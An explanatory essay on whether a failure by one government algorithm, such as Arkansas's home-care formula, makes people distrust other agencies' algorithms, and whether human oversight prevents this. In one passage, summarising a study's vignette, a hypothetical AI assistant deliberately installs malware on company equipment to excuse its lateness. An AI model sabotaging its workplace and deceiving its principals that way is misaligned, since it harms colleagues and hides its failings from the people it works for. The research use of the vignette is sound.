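# Human oversight and the spread of distrust from one algorithm to another

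## What it means for distrust of algorithms to spread

Public agencies use algorithms to calculate benefits, look for fraud and decide how much care a disabled person receives. When one of these systems fails, people who hear about it may lose trust in that system and also in other agencies' systems that had no part in the failure. This loss of trust in the uninvolved systems is the *spillover of distrust*. Agencies often try to reassure the public by promising that a person stays in charge. In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, Journal of Marketing Research, 2023), a promise of that kind seemed to prevent the spillover.

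### The Arkansas case

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a programme that pays for carers to come to the home. The programme is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked her familiar questions and typed the answers into a computer. Her condition had not improved, but this time she received 32 hours. The state's Department of Human Services had replaced the nurse's discretion with a formula that used about 60 of the answers to place each person in a category with a set number of hours.

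In all, 47% of people in the programme lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* recounts that state officials defended the change by arguing that the old method left room for favouritism and that a substantial share of people had gained hours. Recipients answered that the state had produced no data on either increases or cuts.

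Several different kinds of things went wrong in Arkansas. Lawyers discovered during litigation that the software vendor had left diabetes out of the calculation, as The Markup (2020) reported. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours, and may explain part of Dobbs's cut. The state itself chose how many hours to attach to each category, a decision that no software error explains. The department also told people too little. A federal judge ruled against it in 2016 for inadequate notice, and in May 2018 a state judge ordered it to stop using the formula, again over notice. Neither ruling depended on whether the formula measured need worse than a nurse did. By the time of the 2018 order, the formula had governed the care of about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

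Suppose a woman in Kentucky who depends on home care reads about Dobbs. What she should think of Kentucky's system depends on which failure she has in mind and whether Kentucky could share it. A vendor's coding mistake is a reason to worry about that vendor's other customers. A stingy allotment of hours mostly reflects on Arkansas. A flaw in the underlying questionnaire would matter in every state that had licensed it. That could be many states, because interRAI, the research coalition that designed the Arkansas tool, had its instruments in use in nearly half of US states by 2018. But two states with the same questionnaire can still run different systems. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil and published by Upturn, compares five states' algorithms for deciding who is eligible for home care and notes that each state designs its own rules. The algorithms draw on different questions and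 weight the answers differently.

This question has come up in Nebraska, where a resident with developmental disabilities sued in 2026 over the state's new interRAI assessment. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State Over New Disabilities* (2026) cited Arkansas as a place where similar tools had led to major cuts. Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers involved, had brought the Arkansas cases. In August the state hired a consultant to review the tool (Dunker, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*, 2026). A Nebraskan who connects the two states at least knows that the instruments are related, while the woman in Kentucky so far knows only that both states use "an algorithm".

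### Five kinds of distrust

If she is wary of Kentucky's system, her wariness could be any of five things, and ordinary talk of "distrusting algorithms" covers them all.

She may have disliked the idea of a formula setting her care long before she heard of Dobbs, in which case she would have given the same answer a day earlier. This standing dislike of algorithms as a class is called *generalised algorithm aversion*, and it doesn't take a particular failure to trigger it.

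She may think less of the Arkansas formula itself. Most research on how people react to algorithmic error concerns this reaction, in which people judge the system they know has failed.

Someone who reads about the failure of Arkansas's system may think less of Kentucky's as a result. This is where distrust begins to spill over. To detect the spillover, a researcher has to know how much people trust Kentucky's system when they haven't read about a failure elsewhere. This level of trust is the *no-failure baseline*.

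Her trust may also fall further than it would have if a nurse had miscounted Dobbs's hours and Kentucky relied on nurses too. A story about one careless official can lower people's opinions of other officials, but Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people. They call this *algorithmic transference*.

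Finally, she may lose trust in the agency, or in government altogether. The Arkansas court rulings would justify some of this distrust whatever she thinks of formulas, because the department failed to explain the cuts. A person can believe that the arithmetic is right and still distrust the officials who decide what to do with it. In one of their studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants how likely a second police department's system was to go wrong and, separately, how much they would trust the department.

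The difference between a standing dislike and algorithmic transference is easy to lose in the data. In their first study, Longoni and colleagues gave participants a news story based on the Dobbs case. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours and half that a person had. The first group then judged an algorithm working for Kentucky and the second a person working for Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make wrong calculations) to 7 (likely to). This *expected-error rating* is the main measure in their experiments. Write A₁ for the average rating of Kentucky's algorithm after the bad news and P₁ for that of Kentucky's human official, and let A₀ and P₀ stand for the ratings people would have given with no bad news at all. Then

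A₁ − P₁ = (A₀ − P₀) + [(A₁ − A₀) − (P₁ − P₀)]

The study measured the left-hand side. On the right, the first bracket is generalised algorithm aversion and the second is the extra damage that an algorithm's failure does. In an invented example, people initially rate the algorithm 4.5 and the official 4.0, and both ratings rise by 0.5 after the news. The final gap of 0.5 then comes entirely from dislike that existed before the news. If both ratings instead start at 4.0, and the algorithm's rises to 5.0 while the official's rises to 4.5, the final gap is again 0.5, but it comes entirely from the news.

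Longoni and colleagues attribute their effect to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are, not to generalised algorithm aversion. They base this explanation on further experiments, because comparing A₁ with P₁ cannot settle the question.

### Algorithm aversion before and after an error

The broader term *algorithm aversion* means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, often after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In some studies, participants predicted business students' performance from their application files. In others, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Before the paid rounds, some participants saw the model's forecasts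 alongside the true answers, some saw only human forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters every time. The humans made 15 to 29% more error in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97% more in forecasts about the airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In the conditions that showed both sets of forecasts, 83% of participants saw the model beat the human, but these groups were still among the least willing to choose the model. Seeing the human make errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

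Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Confidence in the human forecaster was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only the human's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

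People with no experience of either forecaster therefore began with *more* confidence in the model, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues cite this paper when they write of "generalized algorithm aversion", but the experiments mostly show people losing trust in the same system they had seen make mistakes. The experiments don't rule out that some people already disliked algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that a fair number of participants rejected the model without having seen it make a mistake, and that others kept using it after they had, so seeing errors can't be the only cause.

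These participants' situation also differed considerably from the Arkansas case. They saw a run of modest misses in a forecasting game, with a few dollars at stake, and could switch to a human, which Dobbs could not do. Longoni and colleagues similarly note that in public services generally, people usually cannot choose who or what handles their claim, though they can decide whether to apply.

Preferring human judgment to an algorithm is not always a mistake. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish cases in which the algorithm is known to do better, where aversion looks like an error, from "softer" cases, in which nobody knows which does better, and cases in which people do better, where aversion seems right. Dobbs asked the state to return to human assessment. Without evidence that the formula assessed need better than the nurses had, her request belongs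 in the second or third group.

People sometimes favor algorithms. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect they called algorithm appreciation (abstract reprinted in Collins, *Algorithm aversion*). The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. A public with no settled view of algorithms could be quite sensitive to news about them, and what people hear first would then matter a lot.

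### Who makes the final decision

A *human in the loop* is a person who takes part in an automated decision. The phrase covers very different arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by who makes the final decision in an ordinary case. Here is how four of them would have treated a cut like Dobbs's.

| Arrangement | Who decides an ordinary case | When a person looks at the cut |
|---|---|---|
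| Final decision by a person | A nurse, who has the algorithm's figure in front of her | Before it takes effect |
| Review of flagged cases | The algorithm, unless a rule sends the case to a nurse | Before it takes effect, if the rule catches it |
| Sample checks | The algorithm | Usually afterwards, if the case falls in the sample |
| Appeal only | The algorithm | After the recipient complains |

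Reviewing only flagged cases misses errors that the flagging rule doesn't catch. Suppose Arkansas had sent every cut of more than 12 hours to a nurse. Dobbs, who lost 24 hours, would have had a review. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, would not have had one, because her cut from 46 hours to 35 was only 11 hours. The state later admitted in court that her figure came from the wrong calculation.

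Sample checks are better suited to finding systematic errors than to correcting individual cases. If a nurse had reviewed one in fifty of the 8,000 recipients' cases, she would have seen 160 files. A coding mistake that affected 400 people would have turned up in about eight of them, perhaps enough for her to notice a pattern. The other 392 or so would have had no individual review, and their hours would have been restored only if someone acted on what she found.

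Arkansas offered appeals, but they did little. By De Liban's count, at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* observes that even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to fight the same mistake again.

### The label and the practice

An *oversight label* is a statement to the public that a person supervises the system. It can be accurate and still give people very little information. Arkansas kept sending assessors to people's homes, so the department could truthfully have announced that a trained professional met every applicant, but that professional no longer set the hours. De Liban recalled that when recipients protested, the nurses told them the computer had done it.

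Idaho had the same gap at the appeal stage. It introduced its own home-care formula, and some people's funds dropped by as much as 42%. State officials heard appeals, but according to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch, which sued, they considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the formula's result. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the design of the interRAI tools, says he advises states to give people some room to adjust the algorithm's results, but that Arkansas did not take his advice.

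Longoni and colleagues told one group that a second state's algorithm would make a first calculation and "assist a person who would make the final determination". In the table's terms this is a final decision by a person, the strongest of the four arrangements. Participants had only this description, so they could not tell whether the person would have the time or knowledge to disagree with the figure. The effect did not appear in that group, so the researchers call human oversight a *boundary condition*, meaning a circumstance in which an effect found elsewhere does not appear, whatever the reason. If Kentuckians who read about Dobbs grew wary of a formula working alone, but not of one whose figure a nurse could overrule, the nurse's final say would be a boundary condition.

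## The evidence that one failure damages trust in other systems

Most of the evidence that distrust spreads from one algorithm to another comes from thirteen experiments that Longoni and colleagues ran with 3,724 participants. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined the related question of whether one faulty instrument makes people doubt the good ones beside it, but their findings vary more.

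### Reading about a failure somewhere else

In most of the thirteen experiments, as in the Dobbs study, participants read about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then rate the error they expect from another of the same kind elsewhere. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the results.

The Dobbs study, Study 1a, had 205 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. For Study 1b, the researchers recruited 300 people who matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. They read a real article about how errors in calculating Universal Credit, Britain's benefit for people on low incomes, had left claimants in debt and short of food. They then judged how likely Arkansas was to miscalculate Social Security benefits. The two systems were in different countries and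 paid different benefits, and the only connection participants learned of was that each relied on an algorithm (or a person).

The 202 participants in Study 1c had trained or worked in computing or high technology. They read about a Michigan chef whom the state accused of unemployment fraud after he lost his job. Michigan fined him $10,000 and later reversed the charge, but by then he and his wife had filed for bankruptcy. Participants rated how likely their own state was to get its fraud checks wrong.

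The table gives the average expected-error ratings from these studies and those discussed below. The last column, *d*, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Study and task | Participants | Second algorithm | Second person | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | .36 |
| 1b, Social Security | 300, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | .35 |
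| 1c, fraud checks | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | .34 |
| 4, Social Security | 400 online workers | 4.69 | 4.23 | .32 |
| 6a, disability benefits | 299, representative US sample | 5.32 | 4.77 | .35 |
| 6b, aid to poor families | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | .63 |
| 6c, consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | .65 |
| 7, unemployment benefits | 299 people in three groups | 5.14 | 4.46 | .52 |
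| 8, child-abuse monitoring | 200 people | 5.42 | 4.45 | .99 |

A *d* of .35 is a modest effect. If you picked one person at random from each group in Study 1b, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. But the gap is consistent, at about half a point in each of the first three studies, even though the participants and stories differed.

The technology workers are the most surprising group, because they might be expected to know how differently two pieces of software can behave. But the researchers selected them by field of work or training, and someone can write software for a living without knowing how a state buys or tests a system for detecting benefit fraud.

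The human versions of the stories are a weak point. To keep the two versions alike, the researchers replaced "an algorithm" with "a person" and changed little else, so participants in the human group read that Britain's benefit system relied on a person to calculate what people were owed. No single employee could do that for a whole country. Participants who found the story odd might have taken it less seriously, or might have blamed one incompetent person whom other states were unlikely to hire.

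Study 7 partly answers this worry. Marketing researchers already knew that a scandal at one company can hurt its rivals. Bad meat at Burger King, for example, might put people off Wendy's. Longoni and colleagues therefore added a third group, which read that a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits and then judged another brand. The brand's failure spread no further than the lone official's had. This group gave an average rating of 4.21, close to the 4.46 for a second person and well below the 5.14 for a second algorithm. They mostly assumed that people had made the brand's calculations, and a company that employs people to calculate benefits is believable enough.

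### People who are uneasy with technology

In Study 4, Longoni and colleagues tested whether discomfort with technology widens the gap between ratings of the algorithm and of the person. Before seeing the Universal Credit story, participants rated their agreement with five statements, such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time", on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap grew with discomfort and was statistically significant only for people who scored above 3.17. The average score was 3.41, so the gap was significant even at an average level of discomfort.

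*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* similarly reports that people's negative feelings when automated devices failed predicted a system-wide loss of trust.

In Study 4, uneasy people may have reacted more strongly to bad news about an algorithm, or they may have distrusted Arkansas's algorithm all along. The data fit both explanations because everyone read about a failure before judging Arkansas's algorithm. One of the five statements is about being cautious when replacing people with technology in important tasks, which comes close to describing generalised algorithm aversion.

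### Whether people would still apply

Expecting errors does the most harm if it keeps people from claiming help they need. In Studies 6a to 6c, after the expected-error rating, Longoni and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they needed a service and that their own state used either an algorithm or a person to run it. Participants then rated how likely they were to apply, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), so a higher score means more reluctance.

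In Study 6a, on disability benefits, participants who had read that Michigan's algorithm got most of its calculations wrong scored 3.15, against 2.63 for those who had read the same about an official. The difference was larger in Study 6b, which asked parents and expectant parents about Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a programme of financial help for families with children. They scored 3.97 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after the person's. In Study 6c, a language-processing algorithm or an employee had mishandled most complaints at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices banks and lenders. Participants were asked about sending a complaint to their own state's consumer protection agency, and scored 4.36 after the algorithm's failure and 3.56 after the employee's.

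Participants were guessing what they would do if they were in need. A parent with rent due might well apply for a benefit whatever she thinks of the software. In both benefit studies, every group's average answer was on the "likely to apply" side of the scale. The complaints study was the only one in which the average reader of the algorithm story leaned towards not bothering.

The researchers estimated that expecting errors accounted for about a quarter of the extra reluctance in Study 6a (0.13 of 0.52 points) and Study 6c, and 30% in Study 6b. The remaining reluctance was statistically significant in the two studies with larger effects, so people seem to have had other reasons for holding back. They may dislike a machine assessing their circumstances, or doubt that they could argue with it, even if they believe it is accurate. An agency that proved its system made few mistakes might win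 back only some of them.

Study 8 measured trust in the agency itself. Participants read about a failure at the police department of Allegheny County, where an algorithm or a person was responsible for monitoring and preventing child abuse. They rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that department employed an algorithm or a person. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), trust averaged 2.52 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. This is the largest difference in the series (*d* = 1.13), but also one of the hardest to interpret, because many people would presumably object to a police algorithm that watches families even if they had never heard of a failure in Allegheny County.

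### Adding a group that read no bad news

These studies lack a no-failure baseline. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) came closer to having one. Some participants read about an assistant that behaved badly at work, and others read about one that behaved normally. The assistant was either a chatbot or a human.

In the bad version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupts everyone's work, and colleagues get into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary specialist software by the usual procedure, and nothing much happens. Participants then rated both the assistant and the group it belonged to on three scales from 1 to 7: how likely each was to act immorally (negative moral agency), how likely each was to act well (positive moral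 agency), and how much each deserved moral concern (moral patiency).

In the first study, 720 people judged either chatbot assistants in general or human personal assistants in general. After a neutral story, the ratings for immoral behaviour were almost level, at 2.74 for chatbots and 2.67 for human assistants, so an existing dislike of chatbots explains very little here. After a story about one assistant's misconduct, the ratings rose by 1.19 points to 3.93 for chatbots and by 0.82 points to 3.49 for human assistants. In both cases, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of the whole group.

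The chatbots' extra 0.37 points are in the direction that Longoni and colleagues would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .07). If the effect of misconduct spread equally in both groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The spread was even more similar on the other two scales. For example, the human and the chatbot each lowered their group's score for moral concern by a little under 0.4 points.

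In the second study, 684 participants rated AIs in general at 2.51 for immoral behaviour after the neutral story and 3.61 after the bad one. Their ratings of humans in general were nearly the same after both stories, at 4.05 and 4.15. This time the increase was clearly larger for AIs than for humans (*p* < .001). Distrust also spread among AIs but not among humans on the other two scales.

Manoli and colleagues had changed three things from the first study. They named the assistant "Ezal", which had sounded neither especially human nor especially robotic in an earlier test. They asked about all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants. They also had every participant rate both groups, which may have made people more aware of what sets humans apart. The researchers think that each change made the human assistant seem less typical of the group, while people still saw AIs as much the same.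 Because they made all three changes together, the study can't show which of them mattered.

Much of the difference could come from what people already believed about the wider group. Everybody has a lifetime's experience of human beings, so reading about one more saboteur teaches them little. The starting ratings fit this idea, since participants already thought humans in general fairly capable of wrongdoing. The "double standard" of the title refers to how far opinion moved, because even after reading about the malicious AI, participants rated AIs in general as less likely than humans to act immorally.

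The first study matches the situation of public agencies more closely. Someone who hears that an Arkansas official made a mistake and wonders about officials in Kentucky is thinking about people in one line of work, much as participants thought about personal assistants. When Manoli and colleagues compared groups that narrow, the effects of one person's misconduct also spread to others in the group, and they could not establish that the effects of a chatbot's misconduct spread further.

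The match is still loose, because a chatbot that sabotages its colleagues to hide its own lateness is stranger than a formula that leaves out diabetes, and rating moral character is different from predicting errors. The exclusions from the sample are also a problem. Of the 866 people recruited for the second study, 182 were excluded for giving incomplete answers or failing comprehension checks, including one on whether the assistant was a human or an AI. In both studies, the group that read about the well-behaved human was the smallest, with 160 and 149 people. Some readers may have mistaken a human who "does math calculations" and "summarizes information" for a machine.

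Even so, these experiments show that one AI's actions worsened people's opinions of other AIs, which the comparison of algorithms with people cannot show.

### Faulty instruments beside reliable ones

Human-factors researchers usually have people work with several automated aids at once and make one of them unreliable. They call trust component-specific if it falls only for the faulty aid, and system-wide if it also falls for the reliable ones.

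*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early experiments, from 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one of the plant's three subsystems occasionally failed, people lost trust in that subsystem but continued to trust the others.

Later studies, many of them set in simulated aircraft, mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people steer a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single impression of the whole system's reliability. With only two gauges, a bad aid is half the system, so researchers repeated the test with four gauges and then with eight. Participants still lost trust in the good aids,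 even when they had accurate information about each aid's reliability.

Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, studied passengers instead of operators. Passengers are more like benefit claimants because they depend on systems they neither run nor understand. The 98 participants, all from European countries, imagined a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the mask automation, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at their seat.

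Trust in the five devices, pooled together, was lower after the masks failed (*p* = .003). The pooled result includes the masks themselves, but Winter and colleagues report that trust in the other devices fell nearly as much in most cases. Because the study has a no-failure group for comparison, it is good evidence that distrust can spread from one automated device to another. However, all five devices were on the same aircraft, and a passenger might reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks also neglects its landing gear. The study is weaker evidence that distrust would spread to a less closely related system, such as another state's benefit formula.

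A faulty aid can also increase trust in the aids around it. In Lopez and colleagues' own experiment, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. All the lights worked perfectly at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Half the students used a single voice assistant for the whole house, and the rest used a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. With separate assistants, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale and trust in the other rooms hardly changed. With a single assistant, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the bedroom rose from 45 to 68, and trust in the kitchen and dining room rose almost as much.

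Lopez and colleagues count the single-voice result as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed opinions of the others. For anyone worried about distrust spreading, the direction of that change matters more, and it was the opposite of what spreading distrust would produce. Lopez and colleagues also allow that these students may just have been learning how dependable the other rooms were. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often the students used each assistant.

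Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found that a less reliable teammate can distort how people see a more reliable one, in either direction. Her participants worked with two teammates of unequal reliability on a simulated search of an office building. The size and direction of the distortion depended on whether the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

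In the study with the most experienced participants, fighter pilots worked with drones in realistic scenarios. The researchers found no evidence that a bad experience with one drone lowered trust in similar ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Giving the drones different names and hinting at different capabilities made no significant difference either. The researchers want to see the result repeated in other settings before anyone relies on it.

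The results may conflict partly because the studies ran for different lengths of time. Lopez and colleagues point out that the only three studies to run over several days were among the few to find that people kept their trust in one system separate from their trust in another. Most of the others gave students less than an hour with an unfamiliar system, often under pressure. With practice, people can learn which instrument is unreliable. A person who reads about Arkansas in the news gets no such practice with Kentucky's formula. She may see one decision from it a year and have no way to check whether it is right.

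### Real failures and newer attitudes

Evidence from actual scandals is much thinner. Longoni and colleagues offer one example from retail. Best Buy hired a company called The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored customers and limited what they could return. It wrongly banned many of them. The class action that followed named Best Buy and other companies with automated refund policies. This suggests that distrust spread, but lawyers choose defendants for legal reasons, and the other companies may have treated their customers the same way. None of the research described here includes a convincing field study, which would ask people about an uninvolved agency's system before and after a scandal broke elsewhere. Such a study would also need to follow people who never heard the news, since opinion of algorithms may be shifting anyway.

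*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four further laboratory experiments in which people generalised an AI's errors more widely than comparable human errors. The basic result therefore also holds outside the original team's work.

It is less clear how well the original numbers describe people now. The article by Longoni and colleagues appeared online in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. To most of their participants, "an algorithm" would have meant something an agency or company ran out of sight. The researchers tested participants' knowledge of AI but acknowledge that the test left out everyday familiarity with products such as Siri and Alexa. Manoli and colleagues' participants had somewhat more contact with AI. Nearly half said they owned an AI or robotic device, and roughly a fifth to a quarter said they used one at work.

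Regular use of AI could strengthen or weaken the spillover. People who have tried several chatbots know that they differ, and may be slower to blame one for another's mistakes, but they have also seen more mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment in which 577 people used generative AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the results. The more errors people saw, the less they used the system. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. However, people were reacting to the tool they were using, and that reaction may not carry over to a different system, such as one used by a benefits office.

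There is some evidence that distrust of one algorithm doesn't easily carry over to others. In early 2023, researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided whether they would get the better-paid of two tasks. Those who were told an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and made less effort. But when about 1,500 of the workers answered a survey several days later, the experience had no detectable effect on whether they wanted algorithms to make public policy decisions, even among those the algorithm had turned down.

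Reading experts' comments about AI affected workers' opinions more than experience did. Some workers read these comments as part of the task, and those who read mostly favourable ones were still more supportive of government algorithms days later, including workers who had started out sceptical. Unfavourable comments lowered support for some uses, such as deciding where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Support for using algorithms in parole decisions, which was among the lowest from the start, hardly changed.

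## The experiment in which human oversight removed the effect

Longoni and colleagues tested human oversight in only one of their thirteen experiments, Study 5. They recruited 304 Americans through Mechanical Turk, paid them 35 cents each and divided them at random into three groups. People from Michigan and Ohio, the two states in the story, could not take part.

### What the three groups read

All participants first read the same description of Michigan's disability benefits, which said that the state decides who qualifies by looking at claimants' income, their medical condition, how severe their impairment is, and whether they could return to their old work or do any other. They also read that, on average, between 35 and 40% of disability benefits calculations are inaccurate, and that states take these calculations seriously.

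The researchers had used a similar error rate in earlier studies to keep different starting assumptions about algorithms and officials from explaining the result. The error rate can't remove those assumptions completely because it covers all calculations, whether made by people or algorithms, so a participant could accept it and still suppose that algorithms make most of the mistakes. It also doesn't provide a no-failure baseline, since every group went on to read about a failure.

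Two groups read that Michigan had used an algorithm to calculate benefits and paid people according to its figures. They also read that a state review later found most of the calculations wrong. The other group read the same story with a person doing the calculations. Since "most" means more than half, Michigan had done clearly worse than the average participants had just seen.

The researchers then asked everyone to imagine that Ohio was about to adopt a way of calculating disability benefits. The two groups that had read about an algorithm began to differ at this point.

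| Group | Failure in Michigan | Who or what decides in Ohio | Name for Ohio's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | An algorithm | An algorithm makes the final determination | "Artificial intelligence", which replaces what human intelligence can do |
| Person | A person | A person makes the final determination | "Human intelligence", which uses what human intelligence can do |
| Algorithm assisting a person | An algorithm | An algorithm makes an initial calculation, and a person makes the final determination | "Augmented intelligence", which enhances what human intelligence can do |

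Longoni and colleagues cite no news report behind this story, and it includes no one like Tammy Dobbs. Michigan's real and notorious failure concerned unemployment insurance and was the source of the chef's story in Study 1c. Gilman recounts in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the state's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years without any human involvement. The participants in Study 5 read only a few plain sentences about wrong calculations, in which nobody went bankrupt.

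### The ratings

Participants rated how likely Ohio's decision-maker was to make wrong calculations, on the usual scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.39 for the algorithm working alone, 4.60 for the person and 4.30 for the algorithm assisting a person.

The gap of 0.79 between the algorithm alone and the person is larger than the half-point gaps in Studies 1a to 1c, so such a gap doesn't seem to require a harrowing news story. More strikingly, the expected-error rating was more than a full point lower when a person made the final decision than when an algorithm worked alone.

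Longoni and colleagues report a *t* value for each comparison, which can be used to estimate how precise the difference is. The *t* value is the difference divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary from one sample to the next), so dividing the difference by *t* gives the standard error. For the two algorithm groups, that is 1.09 ÷ 5.77, or about 0.19. Going 1.97 standard errors either side of the difference gives an approximate 95% interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

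| Comparison | Difference in rating | Approximate 95% interval | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone minus person | 0.79 | 0.42 to 1.16 | .59 |
| Algorithm assisting a person minus algorithm alone | −1.09 | −1.46 to −0.72 | .81 |
| Algorithm assisting a person minus person | −0.30 | −0.68 to 0.08 | .22 |

The drop of 1.09 points is well beyond what chance would plausibly produce. Even at the cautious end of its interval, 0.72 points, it is nearly as large as the whole gap between the algorithm alone and the person. If you picked one participant at random from each of the two algorithm groups, the one who had read about the algorithm working alone would give the higher rating about 72% of the time. (The article gives the overall test statistic as 17.99 in one place and 17.79 in another, but the conclusion is the same with either.)

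All three averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards expecting wrong calculations from Ohio. Even those who read that a person would have the final say leaned slightly that way, which is understandable because they had just read that more than a third of such calculations are wrong.

### Not significantly different, or the same?

Longoni and colleagues write that participants made "the same inferential judgment" about the supervised algorithm as about the person, but their data don't establish that. The difference of 0.30 between the two ratings was not statistically significant (*p* = .119), but that isn't evidence that the ratings are equal.

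A study of this size could easily miss a small difference. With about 100 people in each group, a true difference of 0.30 would come out as statistically significant only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would have required more than 300 people per group.

To show that two ratings are practically the same, researchers usually decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits within that margin. Longoni and colleagues preregistered their plan and predicted that human oversight would eliminate the effect, but their article gives no such margin. With a margin of half a point, roughly the gap they treated as meaningful in Studies 1a to 1c, Study 5 would have failed the test, because the 90% interval normally used for such tests runs from about −0.62 to 0.02.

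It would have failed in a direction that helps the researchers, though. They want to show that a supervised algorithm no longer does *worse* than a person after a failure elsewhere, so their claim still holds if it does better. The top of the 95% interval is 0.08, so any remaining disadvantage is probably no more than about a tenth of the 0.79 points that separated the algorithm alone from the person. Longoni and colleagues say the effect was "eliminated", which is a fair description, but "the same" goes too far because the data also fit a supervised algorithm that people trust noticeably more than an official working without one.

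These intervals account only for chance variation in who took part, not for the possibility that participants were responding to something in the description other than the oversight.

### Three changes at once

The two descriptions of Ohio's algorithm differ in who makes the final decision and also in what the algorithm does, since it makes the final determination in one and only an initial calculation in the other. These differences have to go together to some extent, because if a person makes the final decision, the algorithm must do something less than that.

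The experiment did not need to change the method's name. One group read that the proper term for Ohio's method was "artificial intelligence", since an algorithm would replace human intelligence. The other read that the term was "augmented intelligence", since algorithms would "enhance and augment" human intelligence. Replacing people sounds like a threat, while enhancing their abilities sounds like an improvement, so someone who paid little attention to the division of labour in Ohio's benefits office could still have picked up which description was meant to sound better.

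Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared "algorithm" and "chatbot" as names for systems that support people's decisions. In two preregistered studies, participants consistently preferred "algorithm". If changing one word can shift preferences, changing the name and adding a flattering explanation might do so too.

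Two other Mechanical Turk studies in the series offer a partial check on whether the line about replacing human intelligence alarmed people and lowered their ratings of the algorithm working alone. In both, Longoni and colleagues gave a similar error rate and a similar Michigan story, about unemployment benefits, without that line. The second algorithm's average rating was 5.44 in one and 5.28 in the other, compared with 5.39 in Study 5. Comparisons between separate studies are rough, but these suggest that the unfavourable wording did little to widen the gap.

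No other study in the series included a supervised algorithm, so the effect of the favourable wording can't be checked in a similar way. The phrase "enhance and augment" could account for some of the drop to 4.30. It might even explain why the supervised algorithm did slightly better than the person, whose method was described much more flatly as one that "uses what human intelligence can do".

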